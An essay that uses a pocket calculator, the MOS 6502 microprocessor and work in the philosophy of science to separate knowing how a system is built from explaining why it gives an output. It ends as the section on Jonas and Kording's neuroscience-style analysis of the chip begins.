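# Knowing How a System Is Built and Knowing Why It Produces Its Outputs

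## Knowing how a machine is made and knowing why it gives an output

The makers of a machine or program can often document every part of it, but sometimes they cannot explain its behaviour. Philosophers of science discuss this difference under the headings of opacity and transparency, engineers encounter it whenever they debug a circuit or a program, and interpretability researchers in artificial intelligence try to explain the outputs of trained neural networks from their internal workings. Much of the vocabulary is older than today's neural networks and can be introduced with a far simpler machine.

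Suppose someone presses 2 + 3 × 4 = on a pocket calculator and the display shows 14. If they asked why, most people would be satisfied to hear that this calculator multiplies before it adds, so it works out 3 × 4 = 12 and then adds the 2. Many cheap calculators carry out each operation in the order of the key presses, and on one of those the same keys give 20. The answer about multiplying first is an explanation of the output because it describes what in the machine led to 14 and what would have changed it, and is much shorter than a list of everything that happened inside.

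### Bits, transistors and gates

The calculator's chip works with bits, quantities with two possible values, 0 and 1, which it represents as low and high voltages. A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one terminal controls whether current can flow between two others. A logic gate is a small group of transistors whose output bit is a fixed function of its input bits. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. It is based on two transistors in a row, which let current through only when both are on.

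Gates alone can do arithmetic. Two gates can add a pair of bits. One outputs the digit of the sum, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and the other, an AND gate, outputs the carry. A chain of such circuits, each passing its carry to the next, adds longer numbers. In binary, 12 is 1100 and 2 is 0010, and the calculator's last step adds them to get 1110, which is 14.

Even this description leaves out the fact that real voltages pass through every value between low and high. The mathematician Alan Turing made the same point about light switches in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He called it a "convenient fiction" that a switch is always definitely on or definitely off, and said the fiction does no harm for most purposes.

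### Four things a person might have

Knowing how a system is built means knowing its parts, how they connect, and the process that made them. For the calculator's chip, most of this fits in a netlist, the full list of the transistors and the connections between them. An engineer who has the netlist of a chip with, say, 5,000 transistors has every fact about how the parts fit together. But no line of the netlist states the rule "multiply before adding". That rule follows from how a great many gates connect, and the engineer has to work it out, perhaps over weeks, before being able to explain why the calculator gives 14.

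A complete record holds every internal value of the system at every moment of one run. If the chip has about 5,000 internal wires and needs about 10,000 clock ticks to get from the last key press to the display, the record of this one sum is about fifty million bits long. It contains the patterns 1100 and 1110, but it also contains thousands of patterns that made no difference to the answer, and nothing in the record distinguishes them. It also covers only one run, so it does not show what other keys would have produced. Physicists have the same problem. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, quotes Steven Weinberg, who says that a computer following every molecule in a glass of water would give us only "a mountain of computer tape" and asks how anyone would recognize turbulence or temperature in it.

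Being able to simulate a machine is also different from knowing why it gives an output. A program that simulates transistors can run the calculator's netlist and give 14 for these keys and the correct display for any others. A second calculator of the same model does this more easily, but pressing the same keys on it only produces 14 again, without explaining why.

A person can also know why a machine gives an output while knowing very little about how it is made. A schoolteacher who has never seen a netlist can say that a calculator shows 14 because it multiplies first. But the teacher needs some reason to think this is true of that particular calculator, because a toy with 14 painted on its display would also show 14.

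In very small machines, these two kinds of knowledge are nearly the same. Turing describes a wheel that clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless someone stops it with a lever, and a lamp that lights in one of the wheel's three positions. A table with six entries (three positions, lever on or off) describes all of the wheel's behaviour, and "the wheel is in the third position" explains the lit lamp about as well as anything could. The Manchester computer that Turing used had about 2<sup>165,000</sup> possible states, a number some 50,000 digits long. Nobody could write out a table that large, so people describe such a machine by its parts and program, and then have to compute what it will do.

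### Tests of an explanation

Philosophers and engineers have several ways of checking whether "it multiplies before it adds" is a real explanation or just a phrase that happens to fit one output.

One test is whether a person who holds the explanation can foresee features of an output without running the system. The idea comes from physics. In a passage that the blog post *physics by seat of pants* (2009) reprints, Richard Feynman warned that a person can know the mathematics of the equations thoroughly and still not understand the physics. He credited Paul Dirac with the criterion that understanding an equation means having a way to tell what its solution will be like without solving it. Today in Science History, a collection of quotations, quotes Dirac as saying nearly the same thing, citing a book by Frank Wilczek and Betsy Devine. The philosopher Henk de Regt later extended the criterion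 to whole theories. *Understanding and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* summarizes his view: a person understands a theory when they can recognize its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. The owner of the simulator has to run it each time, but someone who knows that the calculator multiplies first can tell without running it that 2 + 3 × 400 will come out just above 1,200, and that swapping the 3 and the 4 in 2 + 3 × 4 will leave the answer at 14.

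What-if questions provide another check, one that philosophers associate above all with James Woodward. Hitchcock and Woodward hold that we explain an outcome by showing what it depends on, which means answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. They require the imagined change to be an intervention, which alters one variable and affects the outcome only through that variable. Controlled experiments try to approximate this. On the chip, an intervention could change the 12 in the register (a small store for one number) to 13 and leave everything else alone. If the display then shows 15, the output depended on that number in the way the explanation implies. Draining the battery would also change the display, but it would be a worse test because it disturbs the whole chip at once.

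Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that Woodward's early theory gives no reason to think a high-level explanation is ever better than a fine-grained physical one, since both can answer what-if questions. The objection also applies to the calculator. A transistor-by-transistor simulation passes the what-if test, because we can change anything in it, run it again and read the display. If it still does not count as an explanation, that is because of two requirements that are not part of the test. The account has to be shorter than the complete record, and a person has to be able to draw conclusions from it without running the machine.

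Prediction is a limited sign of understanding. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* proposes roughly measuring how well a person understands something by the range and precision of their predictions across many possible situations. But long use can teach people to predict the behavior of a device they cannot describe, and scientific understanding also requires being able to communicate what one knows.

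Engineers have a more practical test, which is whether someone can repair the machine. Suppose that the wire carrying the lowest bit of the answer to the display sticks at 1. The original keys now give 15 instead of 14, and 4 × 5 gives 21, but 3 × 5 still gives 15. Even answers are one too high and odd answers are correct, and anyone who knows that the answer travels to the display as bits can tell from this pattern where to look for the fault. A successful repair doesn't prove that the technician knew why the answers were wrong, since technicians also fix machines by swapping circuit boards until the problem stops.

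Repairing a system also requires a specification of what it is supposed to do. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing separated "errors of functioning", in which a mechanical or electrical failure makes a machine depart from its design, from "errors of conclusion", in which the machine may work exactly as designed and still type out something false. In a sample conversation in the paper, the reply to "Add 34957 to 70764" is 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Turing later remarks that a machine programmed to pass for a human being would include deliberate mistakes in its arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away. A reader therefore cannot tell from the wrong digit alone whether it is a slip or part of the design.

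The remaining test is to replace a part with an equivalent. If, according to the explanation, a certain block of the calculator's chip multiplies, an engineer should be able to swap it for one that multiplies by a different method, such as looking up products in a stored table instead of adding repeatedly. If the calculator still gives the right answers, "this block multiplies" was an adequate description. If percentages stop working, the old block was also doing something that the description left out.

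### Levels, opacity and transparency

The replacement test relies on the fact that a person can describe the same machine at different levels, each of which leaves out the detail below it. The best-known scheme is that of David Marr, who studied vision in brains and computers and distinguished three levels: what a system computes, by what procedure it does so, and in what physical parts. At the level of what it computes, the calculator finds the value of an expression in which multiplication comes before addition. Its procedure is to hold the 2 in store, multiply 3 by 4, and then add. The physical parts are transistors, although brass wheels could carry out the same procedure. Swapping one multiplier for another changes the procedure and leaves what the calculator computes alone. (Real processors have more levels than this between the transistors and the program.)

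The right level of explanation depends on the question. To explain why a calculator gives 14 and not 20, we need the rule about multiplying first, and a description of the transistors would not help. But the hardware does matter when the calculator with the stuck wire gives 15 instead of 14, because the wire causes the error.

Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. The calculator's inner workings are opaque to a shopper today but might not be after a course in electronics. Humphreys thinks most computer simulations in science are essentially opaque to every human being, because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand.

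The definition depends heavily on the word "relevant", and Humphreys says that what counts as relevant will vary with the kind of process. In a mathematical proof, one reader may need a step that another finds too trivial to mention. Others have proposed changes to the definition. San Pedro (2020), in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that the usual accounts attribute all opacity to a person's limitations, such as a lack of skill, when some of it has other sources. Schliesser (2026), discussing current AI systems in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, adds a time limit, so that a process is opaque when the person responsible for a decision cannot survey the steps from input to output in time.

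The philosopher Kathleen Creel doubts that speed does much to explain why computations are hard to understand. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) points out that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast for anyone to follow, yet people can understand it afterwards by reading the code and the logs. Slowing a process down doesn't help in the hard cases either. In scientific computing, stepping through a long program might take more than a human lifetime, and someone who had followed every step might still not see how the steps combine to produce the result, or how much each contributed.

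Creel therefore divides transparency into three forms. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the procedure that a program as a whole carries out. Climate modellers lose some of it whenever they add a local fix that has no basis in theory just to make a model run. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realizes the algorithm. Cosmologists lacked it for two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, which contained errors that nobody noticed until scientists on the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same model in both and compared the results. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on particular hardware with particular data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and reading the code will not reveal that they did.

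Creel holds that a person can have any one of these without the others. This directly contradicts Humphreys, who had hoped that breaking a program into acceptable steps would also help people understand the whole. Creel replies that one can always break a program into steps, but that doing so is often uninformative.

One of Creel's examples, LIME, does much better on some tests of explanation than on others. LIME is a program that explains the outputs of other programs, such as one that diagnoses illness from patients' records. It queries the diagnostic program from outside, fits a simple formula to the program's outputs for patients similar to a given patient, and reports the few factors that matter most in the formula, such as sneezing, headache and no fatigue for a diagnosis of flu. Creel counts this as a gain in functional transparency, and the report can be used to answer some what-if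 questions about similar patients. But the diagnostic program never builds such a formula, and Creel concedes that the formula would be of little use for finding faults in how the program works. Under the definition used for the calculator, an explanation must identify what in the system led to the output, so a LIME report is at best part of an explanation.

### What makers know

Giambattista Vico, a professor of rhetoric in Naples, argued in 1710 that the true and the made are interchangeable, so the maker of a thing is best placed to know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giambattista Vico* gives the principle as "The norm of the truth is to have made it". Vico was arguing against Descartes, who had founded knowledge on the mind's clear ideas. He objected that the mind did not make itself, so it does not know how it came to be what it is, however clear its ideas are. The Internet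 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giambattista Vico* explains that the principle also reversed the usual ranking of the sciences. On this view, only God can know nature, because God made it, but people can understand laws and customs because people made them.

A calculator looks like an ideal case for Vico. Its designer, who decided that it should multiply first, can say why it shows 14. The designer knows what each part is for, having chosen it for a purpose, while a factory worker could assemble the same parts without knowing this. The designer's advantage should therefore shrink when makers choose parts in some other way, or when a design has consequences that nobody had in mind.

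In a 1950 paper, Turing answered Ada Lovelace, who had written in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer, "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." A common variant of her claim holds that a machine can never surprise anyone. Turing replied that machines surprised him very often, mostly because he hurried his calculations of what to expect. For example, he might assume that the voltage in one place would be the same as in another. He wrote that people who think such surprises impossible assume that when a mind takes in a fact, "all consequences of that fact spring into the mind simultaneously with it". He called this assumption useful and easy to make, but false.

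The engineer with the netlist is in this situation. The 14 follows from the netlist and the keys, but the engineer may know both without knowing that it follows. A defender of Vico could say that the maker was merely hasty and that more calculation would remove the surprise. Turing half admits this, and it is true for a calculator. But the defence gets weaker as the calculation gets longer, and the amount of calculation needed to work out the consequences of the facts varies enormously from one machine to another.

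Turing also described the opposite case, in which a person has any number of outputs but doesn't know how the machine was built. A small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, took in a sixteen-figure number and gave back another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict a single new one. He was answering people who held that human behaviour follows no complete set of laws because nobody has found such laws. The program showed that a failed search proves little about whether laws exist. At two seconds a reply, an observer could collect about sixteen billion replies in the thousand years Turing allowed, which would cover fewer than two in every million possible inputs. Anyone with a copy of the program could predict any reply by following the instructions, though doing so might not explain the reply.

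The method used to build a machine can also limit how well its maker understands it. Turing wanted the word "machine" to cover the case in which engineers build something that works but cannot satisfactorily describe how it operates, because their method was largely experimental. In the last part of the paper, he suggests such a method, which is to write a program like a child's mind, simpler than an adult's, and educate it, partly by rewards and punishments. The teacher of such a machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", although still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer aims at a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment, and achieves it only "with a struggle". The teacher may know how the machine was made, including every lesson and reward, but did not choose the internal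 arrangements that resulted and so cannot say what each of them is for.

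## The MOS 6502 microprocessor explained from its design

Unlike Turing's teacher, the engineers who designed the MOS 6502 chose its internal arrangements themselves. The 6502 is a microprocessor, a single chip that carries out a computer's programs. A small team led by Chuck Peddle designed it at MOS Technology, a Pennsylvania company that began selling it in September 1975 for $25. Versions of it later ran the Apple II, the Commodore 64 and the Atari 2600 games console. The team drew the chip's layout by hand in coloured pencil on vellum, with a separate drawing for each layer of the fabrication process.

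The pocket calculator's rule about multiplying first was part of its wiring, but a microprocessor reads its instructions from a separate memory, so the same chip can run a cash register or a game depending on what that memory contains. MOS Technology's *MCS6500 Microcomputer Family Hardware Manual* (1976) describes a system of this kind as "very simple in its detail and very complex in its overall operation", because it does complicated jobs through a great many simple steps.

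The MOS 6502 has 4,528 transistors, according to Ken Shirriff's *The 6502 microprocessor chip* (2013). Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, chose the chip as an example of a complex system that people understand at every level, from program flow down to single transistors. They point out that most computer science undergraduates learn how circuit elements make up a computer. A small sum, 9 + 5, can illustrate what those students learn.

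### From transistors to an adder

Of the 4,528 transistors, 3,510 are switches that close when their controlling voltage is high and open when it is low. The other 1,018 are pull-ups, which act like resistors. A pull-up connects a wire weakly to the 5-volt supply, so the wire stays high (1) unless a switch connects it to ground, which pulls it low (0).

Three transistors make a NAND gate. Two act as switches in a row between the output wire and ground, and the third, a pull-up, holds the output high. Current can reach ground only when both switches are closed, so the output is 0 only when both inputs are 1, the opposite of AND. If the two switches sit side by side instead, either can pull the output down, which makes a NOR gate. Shirriff notes that NAND and NOR are much easier to make from these transistors than AND and OR, which is why the 6502 contains so many of them.

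NAND gates are enough to build every other logic gate. Four of them make an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The first NAND gate takes the inputs A and B and outputs N. The second takes A and N, the third takes B and N, and the fourth takes the outputs of the second and third. With A = 1 and B = 0, N is 1, the second and third gates output 0 and 1, and the fourth outputs 1.

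Adding one column of a binary sum takes three input bits: a digit A, a digit B, and the carry C from the column to the right. The circuit has two outputs:

- sum = A XOR B XOR C
- carry out = (A AND B) OR (C AND (A XOR B))

The sum is 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1, and the carry is 1 when at least two of them are. The truth table has eight rows. In the row for A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, the sum is 0 and the carry is 1, because one plus one is two, which is 10 in binary.

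A chain of eight such adders adds two eight-bit numbers, or bytes. In binary, 9 is 0000 1001 and 5 is 0000 0101. The four lowest columns of their sum work out as follows.

| Column | Digit of 9 | Digit of 5 | Carry in | Sum | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Twos | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fours | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Eights | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The four upper columns contain only zeros, so the result is 0000 1110, which is fourteen. Programmers usually write bytes in hexadecimal, with one character for each group of four bits and the letters A to F for ten to fifteen. In this notation the result is 0E.

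The adder is the main part of the chip's arithmetic logic unit, or ALU, which can also combine two bytes bit by bit with AND, OR and similar operations.

### Registers, clock and decoder

The ALU cannot keep a result for longer than one clock tick, so the chip needs places to store numbers. The most important is the accumulator, an eight-bit register that usually supplies one of the two numbers in a sum and receives the answer. Two index registers and a stack pointer help compute memory addresses. The program counter holds the sixteen-bit address of the next byte of the program, which allows for 65,536 addresses. A status register holds several one-bit flags. One of them, the carry flag, stores the carry out of the top column so that a program can add numbers too long for one byte.

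The clock synchronizes all these parts. On a chip running at one megahertz, each cycle lasts a millionth of a second and has two phases. The chip changes the address it sends to memory in the first phase and transfers data in the second. MOS Technology guaranteed that the address would settle within 300 nanoseconds of the start of phase one, and required the memory to have its data ready 100 nanoseconds before the end of phase two. This leaves the memory about 575 nanoseconds to respond. These timing rules keep the chip from using voltages that are still changing, so it is safe here to adopt Turing's "convenient fiction" that each switch is either on or off.

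The remaining large part is the instruction decoder, which takes up roughly the top fifth of the chip. An instruction begins with a byte called its opcode, which the chip stores in an instruction register. A timing counter keeps track of the cycle. The decoder compares the opcode and the timing count with about 130 fixed patterns. *CPU unofficial opcodes*, a page on NESdev Wiki, a reference for people who program Nintendo's 1980s games console, explains that each pattern requires certain bits to be on and others to be off. When a pattern matches, its output wire helps switch on the connections the instruction needs in that cycle, such as the one between the accumulator and the ALU. Several instructions can share one pattern, which saves transistors.

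### Nine plus five in two modes

A programmer who wants the sum of 9 and 5 could write the following eight-bit codes into memory.

| Bytes in hexadecimal | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | CLC | Makes the carry flag 0 |
| D8 | CLD | Makes the decimal flag 0 |
| A9 09 | LDA | Puts 9 in the accumulator |
| 69 05 | ADC | Adds 5 and the carry flag to the accumulator |

The chip fetches, decodes and executes each instruction. For the last line of the program, this takes four cycles. In the first cycle, the chip sends out the address in the program counter, and the memory returns the byte 69, which goes into the instruction register. In the second cycle, the program counter has gone up by one and the memory returns 05. This byte arrives so late in the cycle that the chip only stores it in a latch. In the third cycle, the decoder's control wires connect the latch to one side of the ALU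 and the accumulator to the other, and the adder produces 0000 1110. In the fourth cycle, the result travels back to the accumulator, which now holds 0E. By then the chip has started on the next instruction, because it can fetch one byte while it processes another.

Now suppose the programmer replaces D8 with F8, the code for the SED instruction, which sets the decimal flag to 1. The chip fetches the same 69 and 05 and uses the same adder, but the accumulator ends up holding 14.

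The decimal flag tells the chip to treat each group of four bits as one decimal digit. Four bits have sixteen patterns and a decimal digit needs only ten, so the six patterns from 1010 to 1111 have no meaning. The sum 1110 is one of these. The standard correction is to add six, which skips the unused patterns. This gives 1110 + 0110 = 1 0100, or a 4 with a carry of 1 into the next digit. The upper four bits then become 0001 and the byte is 0001 0100, or 14. The *MCS6500 Microcomputer Family Programming Manual* (1976) uses 79 + 14 as its example. 9 and 4 make 13, which leaves a 3 and carries 1. With the carry, the tens digits add up to 9, so the answer is 93.

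Other processors of the period also added six, but in a separate step. On the Intel 8085, the programmer had to follow each decimal addition with another instruction that corrected the result. *Integrated circuit microprocessor with parallel binary adder having on-the-fly correction*, the patent on the 6502's method, describes how to avoid the extra step. Some gates detect when the lower digit comes to more than nine and send a carry to the upper one. Others correct the bits on their way from the adder to the accumulator. Adding 0110 to four bits, and ignoring the carry, always leaves the ones bit as it is and flips the twos bit. It flips the fours bit if the twos bit was 0, and the eights bit if either of the two middle bits was 1. These rules turn 1110 into 0100 without a second addition.

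The accumulator holds 14 rather than 0E because an earlier instruction set the decimal flag to 1. The netlist, the numbers and the add instruction are the same in both cases. The two programs differ in only one of their 48 bits, since D8 is 1101 1000 in binary and F8 is 1111 1000. An engineer who knew the whole netlist but nothing about the program could work out that the chip can give either answer, but not which one it would give. Explaining the result through the flags also lets us work out what would have happened under other conditions. If the carry flag had been 1 before the addition, the results would have been 0F instead of 0E and 15 instead of 14.

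The decimal flag also keeps its value until something changes it. MOS Technology warns that registers and latches hold random contents when the power comes on, and that the program counter is the only part of the processor that has to start from a known state. A program that never uses CLD or SED could therefore give 0E after one start and 14 after another, and examining the add instruction would not reveal the cause.

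Wiring does help explain the output when two chips differ. Nintendo's console used a version of the 6502 without a working decimal mode. NESdev Wiki's *6502DecimalMode* traces this to the removal of five transistors, three used in decimal addition and two in decimal subtraction. Programs can still set and clear the decimal flag on this chip, but it has no effect on sums. With F8 in the program, a standard 6502 gives 14, while Nintendo's gives 0E because the five transistors are missing.

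The meaning of the answer also depends on the programmer. The byte 0001 0100 is twenty when read as an ordinary binary number. It stands for fourteen only because the programmer chose decimal mode and then reads each half of the byte as a digit.

### Why the levels help

People who explain the 14 this way don't think about 4,528 transistors. Once they have seen why three transistors make a NAND gate, they need only the gate's rule, and the same is true of the adder and the registers. MOS Technology uses this principle throughout the hardware manual. For instance, a memory chip's rule is to return the eight bits stored at whatever address it receives, and the company notes that it makes no difference where the address came from.

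An eight-bit adder has seventeen inputs (two bytes and a carry), so there are 131,072 possible input combinations. Instead of testing them all, someone can make sure that it adds correctly by checking the eight rows of the one-bit table and then checking that each carry goes to the next column.

Designers can also change the inside of a part, as with the calculator's multiplier. The patent shows two slightly different adder circuits, one for the even-numbered bits and one for the odd-numbered ones. Both follow the same truth table, so a programmer doesn't need to know there are two. The 8085's separate correction and the 6502's automatic one also produce the same decimal sums, although the 6502 produces them faster.

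The rule for a part is most useful to people who also know what the part is for. Shirriff explains one small circuit, the overflow flag, down to the regions of silicon. A program can treat a byte as a signed number, in which case the top bit marks it as negative and the largest possible value is 127. The overflow flag warns that a sum has gone outside the signed range. In the comments, a reader works through the gate formula for two numbers whose top bits are 0, with a carry into the top column, and gets 1. The reader expected 0, and asks whether the mistake is in the logic or in "understanding what setting the overflow bit means". The logic was right, and the reader could calculate with the formula but did not know what the flag was meant to indicate. Shirriff replies with the example of hexadecimal 50 + 50 = A0, in which two positive numbers seem to have a negative sum (in decimal, 80 +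 80 comes out as −96).

The same circuit shows that the parts of a real chip can be less separate than they look in a block diagram. The overflow flag is computed from the NAND and the NOR of the two top bits. The adder already produces both, so the designers reused them and added only three gates. A fault in the shared NAND gate could therefore corrupt both the sum and the overflow flag. A repairer who assumed the two circuits were independent might look for two faults.

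### Instructions that nobody specified

An opcode is one byte, so there are 256 possible opcodes. MOS Technology documented 151 of them, which belong to 56 instructions. The other 105 have no official meaning, but the chip acts on them without checking whether they are official. NESdev Wiki's *6502 Unsupported Opcodes* and several other guides describe what happens when a program contains one.

The code AF, for example, loads a byte from memory into the accumulator and the X register at the same time. Programmers call it LAX. The official description of the chip doesn't explain this behavior, but the decoder does. The documented code AD (1010 1101 in binary) loads the accumulator, and AE (1010 1110) loads X. The decoder's pattern for loading the accumulator leaves out one of the last two bits, and its pattern for loading X leaves out the other, which saves transistors. AF (1010 1111) fits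 both patterns, so both registers receive the byte.

Some other codes, which programmers call KIL, stop the chip. At the end of a normal instruction, the decoder resets the timing counter so that the next instruction can begin. A KIL code matches none of the patterns that would reset the counter, so the counter runs past its last position. After that, no pattern that depends on the cycle can match either, and the chip does nothing until someone resets it.

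Both effects follow from the netlist, and anyone who knows the decoder could predict them. A few Nintendo games use unofficial opcodes, so an accurate emulator of the console has to support them. But later versions of the processor could give these codes new meanings, and a program that relied on them could fail on a newer chip. *6502 “Illegal” Opcodes Demystified* raises the question of whether the designers intended any of them, since a few are handy for moving blocks of data. No one could tell from the netlist, because a deliberate extra instruction would look the same as an accidental one.

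Even the documented add instruction has an effect of this sort. According to the programming manual, the chip sets its zero flag to 1 when the result in the accumulator is zero. But in decimal mode, adding 89 and 76 with a carry of 1 leaves 66 in the accumulator and sets the zero flag to 1. This happens because, one level below the instruction, the flag reflects the binary sum before decimal correction. Both halves of that sum are 0000, and the correction then adds six to each, which gives 66.

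Even the netlist is not enough to determine what the chip does with the code 8B. NESdev Wiki's *6502 Opcode 8B (XAA, ANE)* explains that this code connects both the input and the output of the accumulator to an internal bus, so the chip reads and writes the accumulator at the same time, which the designers never intended. Two circuits may then drive the same wire towards opposite values, and its final voltage depends on how strongly each circuit drives it. The wire usually ends up at 0. Programmers summarise the result with the formula (accumulator OR constant) AND X AND operand, in which the constant depends on the individual chip.

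On some chips, no constant works every time. The *Recovered visual6502.org wiki* has a table of chips that hobbyists tested. Synertek made two of them, with date codes three weeks apart in 1983, and both were in the same model of Atari computer. One always followed the formula, while the other departed from it about 95,000 times in a full test, or in 0.6% of cases. People have also seen a single computer give different results for the same inputs.

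A simulator that treats transistors as perfect switches gives one answer for 8B, so it cannot match all of these chips. NESdev Wiki's contributors conclude that no deterministic simulator could, though they think a finer model that includes resistances and better figures for stored charge might explain more. An engineer explaining a particular result would need measurements of the chip that produced it, perhaps including its temperature and supply voltage at the time. The designers' drawings do not contain this information, because they are the same for every chip. Ordinary programs avoid such cases by following MOS Technology's timing rules and using only documented instructions, so the account in terms of bits is enough for them.

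### Who knows a modern chip

Someone who looked at one transistor every second would get through the 6502 in an hour and a quarter. Shirriff contrasts it with an Intel Xeon processor, which he considers "almost hopeless to try to understand." The Xeon has more than 2.5 billion transistors and would take about 79 years at the same pace. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, a leading processor for AI in 2025, has 208 billion transistors, about 46 million times as many as the 6502, and would take roughly 6,600 years.

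Understanding a modern chip is somewhat easier than these figures suggest, because large parts of it are repetitive. A megabyte of typical on-chip memory contains about 50 million transistors, but they form about eight million copies of one six-transistor cell. A person who understands the cell and how the copies connect understands the whole block. The 6502 has similar repetition on a smaller scale, since its registers and ALU are made of eight similar rows, one for each bit. Control circuits are harder to understand because they repeat much less.

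One of Shirriff's readers could not see why people should be unable to understand the Xeon "when it was designed by people", and then wondered, correctly, whether software had done some of the work. Designers of large chips write most of the logic as text in a hardware description language, where a line may specify that one register receives the sum of two others. A program translates this text into gates chosen from a library of ready-made cells. Another program places the cells, perhaps billions of them, and routes the wires between them, and others check the timing and test whether the gates still match the text. The engineer who wrote the line about the sum knows why it is there, but usually doesn't know which transistors carry it out or why the software put them where it did. Peddle's team worked with pencils and had to make these decisions themselves.

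Companies also reuse designs. A chip may include a processor core or memory interface that another firm developed, and the buyer may receive it as a finished layout with a description of its behaviour. The buyer's engineers can then use it without studying its internal design, just as a programmer can use the 6502's adder without knowing that it contains two kinds of circuit.

Knowledge of a chip is further divided between the company that designs it and the company that makes it. Nvidia designs its processors, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes them. TSMC's engineers know the temperatures, chemicals and machine settings for each step, and keep many of them secret, even from customers. They don't need to know what the finished chip will compute. Other companies make the machines that print the patterns, and they have their own secrets.

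MOS Technology also divided the work. Bill Mensch and John Paivinen worked on the 6502's instruction decoder, and Mensch, Peddle and Rod Orgill worked on the ALU and registers. Paivinen also promised the team a new production line, which he had ready by June 1975. But one engineer could still learn how nearly all of the chip worked. For a processor with 208 billion transistors, the complete design is held in a collection of files, and knowledge of how to manufacture it is spread over several companies. An engineer who wants to explain one of its outputs starts at the level where the question arises, then has to find the right file or a colleague who understands it.

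## The MOS 6502 studied without its design

People can explain why a 6502 puts 14 in its accumulator because its makers published manuals about its flags and opcodes. Someone who found the chip without documents would have to discover the flags and opcodes by experiment. Biologists are always in this position with cells and brains, and in two of their best-known papers on method they consider how well their usual experiments would work on electronic devices that engineers already understand.

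### A radio with about a hundred parts

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik worried that people seemed to understand less about how cells kill themselves, the subject of his field, as more papers were published. Biologists had written more than 23,000 papers on a single protein, p53, yet its function only seemed more mysterious. A schoolteacher had once advised him to test any approach on a problem with a known solution, so he imagined biologists trying to repair a broken transistor radio, which has about as many components as a fairly complex signalling pathway in a cell.

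The biologists would begin by buying a large supply of working radios and sorting the parts by shape and colour. Then they would remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles, and see which damage stopped the music. One of them would find that the radio needs a certain wire to play, and would follow it to a long extendable metal object, which they would name the Most Important Component. A student elsewhere would find that the radio can play without this object but needs another, made of graphite. After a long dispute, someone would discover a switch that determines which of the two the radio needs. An engineer would probably recognise two aerials for different wavebands and the switch that selects between them. The biologists' findings would all be true, but they would not include the fact that the long object picks up radio waves.

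Lazebnik grants that such a catalogue sometimes leads to a repair. If a part that is red in every working radio is black and smells burnt in the broken one, replacing it will probably help. But the radio also has tunable parts, and it will stay silent if several of them are set wrong. In that case every part is present, looks normal and connects to the right neighbours, so comparing the radio with a working one reveals nothing. Removing parts doesn't help either, because the radio stays silent whichever part is removed.

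He thinks engineers would succeed because of the language they use. A circuit diagram follows fixed rules, so any trained engineer reads it the same way and can spot a familiar module, such as an amplifier, in an unfamiliar device. The diagram also gives the quantities needed to calculate what each part of the circuit should do. For example, it includes a capacitor's capacitance but not its colour. Biologists' diagrams, with a favourite protein in the middle and arrows to everything else, rarely allow such calculations.

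This explains the mistuned parts well, but the comparison is uneven because Lazebnik assumes that the biologists know only that the box should play music, while his engineer already knows what radios are for and what they usually contain. Nobody actually repaired the radio, either. According to a caption in the essay, the diagram of this radio was lost, which partly explains why it was still broken. The engineer's advantage may therefore come as much from having the diagram and knowing about other radios as from the language engineers use to draw it.

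### From a chip to a netlist

Jonas and Kording took up the idea with a larger device and ran the experiments. Jonas's *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* describes the circular problem that motivated the project. Neuroscientists don't know whether their algorithms will be useful because they don't yet have the data, and they don't know whether the data will be useful because they can't test the algorithms. With a 6502, researchers could have all the data they wanted and check their conclusions.

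The data came from a netlist that Greg James, Barry Silverman and Brian Silverman had recovered from the chip. Archaeology's *"Digital archaeologists" excavate the microprocessor* reports that the original schematic had disappeared, and that James bought two 6502s for $10 each in 2009. He dissolved the plastic package in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the metal on top, etched it away and photographed what was beneath. The team then traced the shapes in each layer. A transistor appears wherever a wire of one material crosses a conducting region of another, so a computer could work out the netlist from the overlaps. In *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action* (2010), James, Silverman and Silverman report that they made eight errors among more than 20,000 components and corrected them all while tracing.

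The photographs showed the 3,510 switches but not what distinguishes the 1,018 pull-ups. The team inferred those from their positions in the circuit, so even this netlist depended on some knowledge of how such chips work. The netlist later passed what was in effect a replacement test of the whole processor, when an enthusiast loaded it into a programmable chip, plugged the chip into an old Atari 2600 and played games on it.

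Jonas and Kording used a simulator that tracks every wire and transistor in the chip. It runs 1,000 clock cycles per second, about a thousandth of the real chip's speed, and produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. The data are complete and free of noise, and an experimenter can change any transistor at any moment. Neuroscientists have no comparable data or control for any animal.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours" and simulated ten seconds of each. Each game is a program on a cartridge, and the analyses used the chip's wiring and activity but not the program listings.

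### Sorting and disabling transistors

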